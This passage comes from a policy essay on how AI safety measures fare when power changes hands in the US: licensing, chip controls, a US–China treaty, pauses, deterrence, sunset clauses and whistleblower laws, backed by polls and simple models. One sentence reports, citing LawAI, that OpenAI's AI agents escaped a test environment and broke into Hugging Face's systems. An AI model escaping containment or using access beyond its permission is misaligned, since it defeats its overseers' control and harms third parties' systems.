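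Inaction can also weaken a policy. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, examine what they call drift, in which rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effect. A minimum wage that does not rise with prices buys less each year, and a fixed number of inspectors covers a shrinking share of a growing industry. Opponents of a law often prefer drift to repeal because blocking an update is easier and fewer voters notice. In what Galvin and Hacker call conversion, officials use an existing rule for a new purpose, much as Trump's administration turned a system for withholding chips into a source of revenue.

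Lawmakers can prevent some drift by writing updates into the original law, as they do when they tie pensions to prices. An AI law could divide its compute threshold by three every year to match the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ by 2031 without another vote. As computing became cheaper, the law would also cover more companies each year, and some of them would oppose it.

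Drift can also create new supporters for regulation. Galvin and Hacker found that groups that lose from drift often turn to a part of government their opponents do not control. AI regulation seems to follow this pattern, since California and New York passed AI laws while Congress was failing to pass one.

### What thirteen cases can't settle

Thirteen policies are too few to separate the effects of the table's five characteristics besides legal form, which would have 32 possible combinations even if each were a yes or no. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a cheap policy may attract support from both parties and also survive, without the support and the survival affecting each other.

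The cases are famous or recent, were chosen because they bear on AI, and are almost all American. Research on policy feedback has a similar bias. Patashnik and Zelizer cite the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that scholars have mostly studied policies where feedback appeared, such as pensions, rather than those where it might have appeared but did not.

These policies may have lasted partly because of when they began. The halt in testing, the ozone treaty and Nunn–Lugar all started between 1987 and 1992. According to the Watson Institute's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, feedback theory developed when American parties were much less polarised, which made it easier for new programmes to become established. The same policy adopted today might not last as long.

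The table's largest gap is that it omits policies that were never adopted. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto climate agreement but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against a deal of that kind. Politicians often drop a plan when they expect their successors or opponents to destroy it. The policies in the table got past that stage, so their record is probably better than most AI policy proposals would achieve.

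## Support across parties and the dispute over lock-in

AI safety has broader support than the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement had at the start. Most Democratic and Republican voters want stricter rules, and members of both parties have sponsored bills. But voters' agreement weakens when a poll mentions what people might have to give up for safety. People who want AI regulation also disagree about lock-in, which means deliberately making a policy hard for later governments to undo. Some favour it, but others think it would be a mistake while people know so little about the technology.

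### What voters in each party want

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. It was 6 points in a May 2026 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and 7 points in *Trump and AI*, a September survey of 1,007 likely voters that offered a similar choice. The gap was 24 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which asked whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a 13-point gap in October. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported a 12-point gap in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation.

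| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Fox News | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| *Trump and AI* | "Safety", when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Star-Telegram | Support a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | – | 64% |
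| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |

None of these questions mentioned China, which divides voters more. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters cared especially about staying ahead. Fox also found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. That result matters more than general support for regulation for a treaty that needs the votes of a dozen or so Republican senators.

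Voters' trust in a regulator also seems to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. The likelier reason is that Trump had replaced Biden, not that Democrats were more worried about AI. Pew's earlier survey, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the technology. If trust does depend on the president, many voters could change their minds about a federal AI agency whenever the other party wins the White House.

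Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described a mid-September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure about it.

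Voters divide much more sharply by party when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues tested, but nearly three times the gap on whether the government had done too little.

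### How a new issue becomes partisan

State legislatures offer an early look at how this sorting happens. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined the hearings and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They looked for four possible triggers of party conflict: how politicians defined the problem, what kind of rule they proposed, who testified, and which established policy area the bill fell into.

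In 2019 a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed regulating software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and it barely got out of committee. The sponsor then dropped that requirement but kept a duty to open the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry had helped draft the bill because software that sent more defendants home without bail threatened its business.

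In Illinois, by contrast, Republican support fell. Both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with ten insurance associations opposed and twelve civil rights and consumer groups in favor. A year later, a stricter Colorado measure that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools won Republican votes. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it.

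About 65 percent of legislators surveyed thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less willing to build the government's expertise in AI. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on light rules is a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a duty to disclose because it requires little, and Democrats may accept it as a first step towards stronger rules.

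Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, and the study predates the public release of ChatGPT. It also covers only bills that passed, none of them about catastrophic risk. Still, its findings are discouraging for licensing, which needs both formal rules and expert staff. Both parties can accept a light requirement such as publishing safety plans.

Supporters of a bill can also move it into a policy area where it has more support, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Putting chip controls in the defence bill is a federal example, since many Republicans who dislike regulating business will vote to keep technology from China. But the policy may then cover only the dangers that national security officials care about. Trump's 2026 testing order, for example, covers only hacking.

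### Divisions in Congress and inside the parties

Congress has voted on AI too rarely to reveal a firm party line. The 2025 ban on state AI laws passed the House with only Republican votes, but it was a small part of a huge budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it. The Senate then removed the ban almost unanimously.

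Sponsorship is a little more informative. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with a group of three Republican and three Democratic senators. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have jointly proposed a federal programme for evaluating advanced models. But Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that Washington has treated such proposals as "messaging bills" without a serious chance of becoming law. Senators risk little by sponsoring a bill they expect to fail.

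Republicans disagree about what AI policy is for. Nearly all of them want to win the AI race with China, but Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* distinguishes four things they could mean by winning: military supremacy, diplomatic leverage, export earnings, or a world that runs on American models. A politician who wants leverage will ration chips, while one who wants export earnings will sell them. Leicht also expects conflict over jobs, because the party depends on both workers who fear automation and technology donors who profit from it. Many Republicans also distrust both large technology companies and any agency big enough to control them.

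These disagreements became public in 2026. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the government might need a process like the Food and Drug Administration's to check models before release, according to the Civitas Institute. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner called the administration's shift a "textbook overcorrection".

Leicht thought in 2025 that AI policy was easier for the left, which already favoured regulation. Since then Democratic governors in California and New York have insisted on weaker laws than Democratic legislators wanted, and other Democrats have proposed halting advanced development altogether. After the November elections Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, complained that the party still had no compelling plan. (The second author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

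Campaign money has not yet pushed AI towards one party. AI companies and their supporters put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, according to Schneier and Sanders. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded the group.

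Both networks set up separate committees to back Democrats and Republicans. Each party therefore has members who owe something to each network, so it should be slower to settle on a party line. The arrangement also means that a politician of either party who proposes strict rules can expect a well-funded opponent.

### Whether Biden's order was a mistake

Some people who lobbied Congress on AI safety think the movement hurt itself by relying on Biden's 2023 executive order. They argue that advocates should endorse only proposals with named supporters in both parties, which no executive order can have. The order could reduce catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. Real protection would have required legislation, and going around Congress made Republicans less willing to pass it.

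Defenders reply that Congress was not going to act. Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 laws in 2023, and people who expected dangerous models within a few years could not wait for it. The order also made safety testing more prominent and put the regulation of training, as well as release, on the political agenda. However, requiring companies to report alarming test results gives them a reason to avoid getting such results.

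The order did give Republicans a target, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal it. But no safety bill was close to passing in 2023, so it is hard to show that the order prevented one from becoming law. According to one lobbyist, Republican staff in Congress were still open to reducing catastrophic risks in 2025 and were waiting to hear the new administration's position.

Another part of Biden's AI policy, the rules for the government's own use of AI, fared better because it had Republican origins. Trump issued principles for such use at the end of his first term, and Biden's budget office turned similar ideas into binding rules in 2024. In *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared those rules with the ones that replaced them in April 2025. Agencies must still test systems that affect people's rights or safety, assess their impact, keep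 humans in charge and publish a list of their AI uses. The new rules dropped a duty to notify people affected by such systems and equity measures that went beyond existing law. The White House nevertheless presented its version as reducing Biden's "onerous rules".

Advocates might therefore have done better to base the 2023 reporting duty on something Trump had already signed. The comparison is limited, however, because rules for federal agencies cost AI companies very little.

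### Laws that work under a hostile government

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* assumes that a law's supporters will lose power. Engineers use "graceful degradation" to describe a system that keeps working after a part fails, like an aeroplane that can land after losing an engine. The essay treats the executive branch as the part most likely to fail, so it argues for writing duties into statute and giving more power to courts, Congress and the states.

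Its main example is Grassley's whistleblower bill. Existing laws mostly protect workers who report illegal acts, so an engineer who reports that a model did something dangerous in testing may not be protected if no law was broken. The bill would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. A worker punished for speaking up would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court.

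A hostile Labor Department could therefore stall a case for about six months rather than a whole presidential term. As the essay admits, the department could also rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline, but it would at least have to take a position on the record. The bill keeps the worker from being ruined, but somebody in government still has to act on the warning.

The essay also recommends giving Congress its own technical experts. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed scientific questions for members of both parties. A Democratic and a Republican senator recently proposed reviving it. A president could not dismiss its staff, but Congress could close it again, as a new Republican majority did in 1995.

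Another proposal would give state attorneys general technical help through a network based at the Federal Trade Commission. The essay concedes that this would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber. The proposal's design is also flawed now that the president can dismiss the commissioners at will. A network based in a university or run by the states would suit the essay's purpose better.

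### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock, both of LawAI, start from uncertainty about the technology rather than distrust of the next president. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody can yet predict its capabilities or dangers. They also assume that some government oversight will be unavoidable and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. The strategy is "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited public money on preparation. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost many times over.

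They propose that governments should:

- make developers publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately, then add audits;
- protect employees who disclose serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law;
- set up secure ways to share information among agencies, companies and allied countries;
- write flexible rules, including "if-then" rules that start only when a specified event occurs, and let an agency define which models they cover;
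- put the American testing centre into statute with more money and a broader mandate, and support independent testers;
- publish voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of models, possibly as a condition of federal grants and contracts;
- hire more experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve corps for emergencies;
- override state AI laws only narrowly, and only after settling on a federal approach.

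The last proposal treats deregulation as a possible form of lock-in. Because Congress passes so few laws, a broad ban on state AI rules would probably stay in force for years with nothing to replace it. Winter and Bullock say Congress has never overridden state laws on an emerging technology without first deciding how to regulate it.

Both essays support Grassley's bill, but they disagree about how much to leave to officials. Winter and Bullock point to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition quickly, without waiting for legislators to pass a new bill.

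But an agency can change a definition to please a new president. American officials have already relaxed limits on refrigerants and chip exports that Congress had left to their discretion. Winter and Bullock would guard against abuse through oversight by Congress and the White House, but this does not help if the White House is responsible for the abuse. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting an agency tighten a threshold freely but requiring a vote to loosen it.

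A government that keeps its options open also has to be willing to use them. If one administration hires excellent testers and the next ignores their findings, the country will have had the option to act but not used it. Expert staff are also among the easiest things for a new government to lose.

Judgements about when to stop preparing and start regulating can change quickly. In July 2026, according to LawAI, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The next month Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, said that voluntary reporting had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate.

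### The case against lock-in

Early rules may turn out to be wrong. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. Such errors are more worrying because Freitas-Groff found that narrowly passed state policies often last a century. An AI law aimed at the wrong danger could take up inspectors' time and use up political goodwill for decades.

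A later government could also turn strong powers against its critics. In 2026 the Defense Department tried to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. To Winter and Bullock, officials appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies. They acknowledge that, in a real emergency, people might want a president to be able to cut off an AI company quickly. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason.

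The democratic objection applies even to a well-designed law. Voters in 2036 will know far more about AI than voters in 2026, and they may reasonably want stricter rules, looser ones or none. A law that today's majority makes nearly impossible to repeal would deny them that choice.

Leaving AI unregulated can also deny future majorities choices, because they cannot recall a published model. This is a good argument for restricting the few irreversible actions, but a weaker one for restricting everything else, since delay also causes permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom an AI-designed drug would have saved.

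### Peterson's model of inherited procedures

A bad government can learn from the rules meant to restrain officials how to get around them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this problem mathematically. The model covers governments' own use of AI to make administrative decisions, not the regulation of AI companies.

An agency that uses AI to handle licences or benefits, for example, needs to check that its decisions are lawful. It sets standard criteria, and any proposed decision that fails them gets a closer look. If an autocratic president later took over and wanted to use the agency against opponents, the older system would require many officials to cooperate, and some might refuse or leak. With a standardised system, loyal staff can keep submitting versions of a decision until they learn what passes.

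The model has separate terms for open abuse, which breaks the rules, and abuse that stays formally within them. If open abuse succeeds with probability *O* and abuse within the rules with probability *W*, the chance that at least one succeeds under an autocrat is 1 − (1 − *O*)(1 − *W*). Standardising the review lowers *O*, because violations become easier to spot, but raises *W*, which Peterson sets at 1 − e^−(*b* + *kxs*). Here *s* is the degree of standardisation, *x* is how much of the government's work passes through the system, *b* is the risk without the system, and *k* is how easily insiders can exploit it.

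The following invented figures take *b* as 0.1 and *kx* as 0.5.

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds (*O*) | Abuse within the rules succeeds (*W*) | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Half (0.5) | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Full (1) | 0% | 45% | 45% |

In Peterson's model, the first steps towards standard review make the country safer, but later ones undo most of the gain. This reversal depends on the assumption that each step prevents less open abuse than the one before. Peterson has not tested the model against data, and notes that clearer rules might also shrink the grey area that an autocrat exploits, which could remove the reversal.

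The model also suggests that a later democratic government would repair only part of the damage, because agencies would by then depend on the system and rebuilding it would be expensive. Peterson proposes limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and giving courts and other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly. Detailed records are still useful, because they help outside overseers catch abuse without necessarily helping insiders practise.

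### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause, which gives a law an expiry date, is an obvious compromise. It can win votes from legislators who fear a permanent mistake, and it forces a later Congress to look at the evidence. It also means that inaction helps the law's opponents instead of its supporters. Forty-one senators can normally block a bill, so 41 supporters can protect a permanent law from repeal, but 41 opponents can end a law with a sunset clause by blocking its renewal.

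The 1994 federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to attach a renewal to another gun bill, but that bill failed, and the ban expired in September without a vote to repeal it.

Short terms make the danger worse. An AI law with a three-year sunset would need three renewals in ten years. If each renewal had an 80 percent chance, the law would have a 51 percent chance of lasting the decade. A permanent law would have about the same chance of surviving two presidential elections if a new governing party would repeal it half the time.

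A scheduled review is safer for the policy because the law stays in force while legislators reconsider it. The European Union's AI Act requires regular reviews and lets officials update many details, but Winter and Bullock point out that its basic definitions are still fixed. For example, the act regulates models rather than companies, which has caused confusion about when a modified model counts as new. A review can also give legislators an opportunity to weaken a law, and a government that dislikes the findings can ignore them.

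LawAI has proposed a compromise called an "automatability trigger", under which Congress would pass a safety rule now, but the rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying. In one example, the commerce secretary would first have to find that a tool could identify the models covered by the rule with error rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 a model. Supporters of regulation would get a commitment, and opponents would avoid high costs in the meantime.

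The proposal concedes that a secretary who opposed the rule could delay that finding. Congress could prevent this by starting the rule on a fixed date unless the secretary showed that no such tool existed. A cheap compliance tool is also an imperfect sign of danger, since a model could become dangerous before anyone had built the tool.

Legislators could put sunset clauses on the powers a bad government would most like to inherit, such as emergency authority over companies, and make duties to disclose dangers permanent. They can also choose what happens when a clause expires. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, for example, power would return to the states.

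## How each AI safety strategy fares when power changes hands

Suppose a president who opposes AI safety policy takes office in January 2029 with narrow majorities in Congress. Some safety measures would end within a day, while others would still be working a year later. The table compares seven strategies by what has to continue without a break, what the new president could undo in the first year, what would be lost in a four-year gap, and whether the strategy needs support from both parties before it starts.

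| Strategy | What has to continue | What a hostile successor could undo in a year | Cost of a four-year gap | Both parties needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Reviews and enforcement | Most of the strictness, but not the statute | Small or total, depending on what companies release | Yes |
| Chip controls | Sales limits and tracking | Any limit that Congress has not put into law | Chips sold in the gap stay sold | Only for limits in statute |
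| Treaty on advanced AI | Inspections in every major country | Compliance at once, membership after the notice period | Probably total | Yes |
| Pause | The halt itself | All of it if it rests on an order; enforcement if it rests on a statute | Much of the delay, but not the safety research | Yes, if it must outlast one president |
| Deterrence | Spying, means of attack and believable threats | American threats, but not Chinese ones | None or total, depending on what rivals finish | No |
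| Disclosure, whistleblower and liability rules | Courts, and people who act on reports | Federal use of the reports | Small | Only for federal laws |
| Research and company measures | Money and the companies' willingness | Public funding | Small | No |

### Licensing

The kind of licensing that *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses requires an agency to judge each new frontier model before anyone can steal or release it, and to be willing to refuse to license some.

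A hostile president with fewer than 60 supportive senators could not get the licensing law repealed. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could replace the agency's leaders on the first day, and the new leaders could approve every application. The ban on releasing a model without a licence would not prevent this. Tests that Congress has written into the statute would hold up better, because courts can enforce them.

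The president could also tell officials to ignore companies that never apply. Relying on that would be risky for the companies, because the federal government generally has five years to seek a fine or bring criminal charges. A company that broke the law in February 2029 could still face both in February 2033, under the next president. An outgoing president could pardon the crimes or settle the civil claims cheaply, but a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a model might not want to count on either.

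The agency would lose its experienced examiners during four years of automatic approvals, and the harm would be far greater if a developer published a dangerous model in that time. Licensing is also far from winning Republican support. Even the stricter draft of Trump's testing order, which he refused to sign in May 2026, explicitly created no mandatory licensing requirement, according to TRT World.

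### Chip controls

Hendrycks and colleagues want to control chips mainly to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting powerful AI. They distinguish technical problems that can be solved once, such as adding a location feature to a chip's software, from "wicked" problems that need constant adaptation. Enforcing export controls and checking that owners have retired old chips are wicked problems, so each new government has to take them up again.

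Chip controls can start without a new agreement between the parties because both already support some version of them. A later administration that opposed them could relax most of them within weeks, since the Commerce Department sets them. The licence ban in the 2027 defence bill would be harder to undo if it became law.

After a lapse, chip controls would be easiest to restart at the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that governments could easily control the supply of new chips, because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. It describes finding existing chips as only slightly harder, but a lapse would make that a much bigger job. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, chips made during a four-year lapse would account for about 94 percent of the stock by the end. The returning government would have records for only the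 other 6 percent.

### A treaty on advanced AI

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require far more upkeep than chip controls. Scher and colleagues would have governments trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to large data centres. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables could help keep a data centre from training models.

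The draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise the amount of training that the same number of chips could do would triple every year. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. The United States and China would interview some of them, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

A new American president could not weaken the text alone, because amendments would need the consensus of an Executive Council that included both the United States and China. A technical body could tighten the limits, but the council could veto its changes, so a hostile president might be able to block every update. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, after four years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

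Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the nuclear treaties with Moscow. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. On paper, if a president gave notice in January 2029, the country would leave in January 2030 with no large AI data centres.

A president who wanted to leave in order to race ahead would hardly accept that. The president could more easily stay in the agreement formally, turn the inspectors away, and still have the chips to train on. Scher and colleagues concede that withdrawal is difficult to prevent in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

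Such a president would have more to fear from other countries than from American law. The draft lets members respond to a dangerous project, even in a country that has withdrawn, with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes. Scher and colleagues also describe stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. An American election would not disable these safeguards, because foreign governments would partly control them.

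The agreement would need votes from 67 senators, implementing laws, and money for inspections, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. They outline a path that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. The first steps need no vote in Congress, so a later president could easily drop them, though little would be lost.

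### Promising continuity to China

In talks on AI, China could ask the US to guarantee that a future president will not leave the deal. Iran wanted the same guarantee from Joe Biden, but no president can give it.

The most detailed recent scenario for a deal between the United States and China is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race and end up delaying superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and give each country the means to destroy the other's AI computing power. The deal would have to survive American handovers in January 2033 and January 2037. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a president could neither start the deal alone nor bind the country to it for a decade. Private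 companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a treaty needs the Senate's approval.

Changes of government in the United States could determine whether China should accept a deal. Suppose China gains 10 from a deal that lasts and loses 20 if the United States abandons it midway, because China has held back while American companies prepared to race. If the United States stays with probability *q*, the deal is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) to China, which is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. An agreement that a hostile party would drop half the time has about a 50 percent chance of surviving two American elections, so China should refuse it. If better terms cut the loss from abandonment to 5, China should accept, because it would gain whenever *q* was above one third.

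These numbers are invented, but they suggest that negotiators can make up for an unreliable partner by making betrayal less damaging. The two countries could trade small steps, so that neither is ever far ahead in keeping its promises. They could also rely on kill switches that would disable a cheating country's data centres.

A kill switch creates a new danger because every future president inherits it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China might refuse for fear that "a senile or unstable US President" would use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Its other main objection is that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's computing power. One of the scenario's authors replied that governments would have to muddle through case by case, but that this would still be much better than the present race.

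*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to restrict trade to push it towards a mutual deal. But a deal that let China catch up would be easy to campaign against in the United States, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would give up the American lead. The terms most likely to bring China in are therefore among the most likely to make a later president withdraw.

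The United States and China have so far promised each other very little. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the leaders left unresolved.

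### A pause that ends after four years

Advocates of a pause differ on what should happen first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project and their colleagues say that ideally the whole industry would pause and governments would follow with an international agreement. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

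A president could end a pause in a day if it rested on an executive order. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a later president who opposed the halt could lawfully end it by having the new department write lenient safety rules. Writing those rules would usually take more than a year, but the president could stop enforcing the halt in the meantime.

Suppose a pause begins in January 2029 and a new president ends it in January 2033. If chip factories kept working, the world's AI computing power might double every year, growing 16-fold over the four years. If researchers kept finding better algorithms at the slowest rate Barnett cites, each operation would accomplish 81 times as much. Together, these gains would let developers train with about 1,300 times as much effective computing power as before. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang, and its size depends on what the pause covers.

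| What the pause stops | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16 times | 81 times | About 1,300 times |
| Large training runs and half of algorithmic progress | 16 times | 9 times | 144 times |
| Large training runs and all algorithmic progress | 16 times | None | 16 times |
| Large training runs, all algorithmic progress and growth in chips | None | None | None |

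Without a pause, developers would also have reached the 1,300-fold level by 2033, but in stages. If a new generation of models had come out every six months, each would have used about 2.4 times as much effective computing power as the last, and testers and governments would have had eight chances to notice something going wrong. After the pause, one company could make the whole increase in its first big training run, within months.

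The real jump would probably be smaller. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, though they would still want some to run existing ones. Many algorithmic ideas also have to be tested in large experiments, which the pause would forbid. But a single idea can make a large difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about seven. A researcher who found a similar improvement during the pause could keep it secret until the pause ended.

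Supporters of a pause can reply that safety would also have improved in that time. Researchers would have had four more years to study existing models. Governments could have trained inspectors, and companies could have repaired vulnerable software and improved their defences against thieves. These gains would remain after a president lifted the pause. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions they propose only after alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had built a record of success over several years. A four-year pause might produce part of that record.

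The reply is weaker if the worst problems appear only in models more capable than any researchers could study during the pause. Scher and colleagues expect this of the hardest alignment problems. A government that lifted the pause because it doubted the danger might also ignore the safety research.

A pause that lapses is better than none only if the safety work done during it outweighs the sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If four years of safety work cut the risk from the next models by a third, and the jump raised it by a quarter, the risk would be 0.67 × 1.25, or about 83 percent of what it would have been without a pause. If the jump doubled the risk, the pause would have increased the risk overall. Nobody knows the real figures, but a pause is more likely to help if it also slows the growth in chips and algorithms, or if it ends in steps, with a limit on training that rises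 each year. A successor who could cancel the pause could usually cancel the steps too, unless Congress had put them into the same law.

No pause is likely to last indefinitely. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one commenter pointed out that a deal to stop all AI progress could not last thousands of years, and that the world would have to choose again when the deal ended.

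### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already approaching a standoff based on threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher agree that the world may end up there by default. They add that attacks might not be necessary, since governments might restrain their own companies to avoid provoking one.

Deterrence is unusual among the seven strategies because part of it does not depend on the United States. A new American president could drop the threat against Chinese projects in the first week, but China could go on threatening American ones. Without the American threat, however, Chinese projects would face one less restraint.

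Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep the standoff stable, including clear steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. A new president won't change where existing data centres are, but may change the steps of escalation, since each president can decide what counts as a provocation. China would have to work out a new president's limits every four or eight years, and a wrong guess could start a conflict.

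Nuclear deterrence has an advantage when power changes hands, because radar can show whether a country has launched missiles. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that AI has no comparable signal. A president would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a project is dangerous, and a successor could listen to different experts.

Deterrence does not need bipartisan legislation, but it works better if both parties endorse it. Rivals will discount a threat that the opposition has promised to withdraw.

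### Disclosure, whistleblowers and liability

Rules that protect whistleblowers, require companies to publish their safety plans or make developers pay for harm depend less on each new government, because they also rely on employees to report dangers, injured people to sue and judges to decide the cases. A hostile administration could leave incident reports unread and, under Senator Grassley's bill, stall a whistleblower's complaint for about six months. It could not easily stop private lawsuits or investigations by state attorneys general.

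Scher and colleagues would go further and offer asylum to people who reveal a forbidden AI project. Almost every other protection for whistleblowers depends on their own government, whereas asylum works even if that government is running the project.

Four years of neglect would do limited damage. A safety plan a company published in 2030 could still be used as evidence in 2033, and a lawsuit begun under one president would continue under the next. New federal rules need votes from both parties, but states can pass their own, as California and New York have.

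These measures survive so well partly because they put few restraints on companies. For example, none lets an official stop a release. Their main value may be giving a later government the evidence it needs to do more.

### Research and company measures

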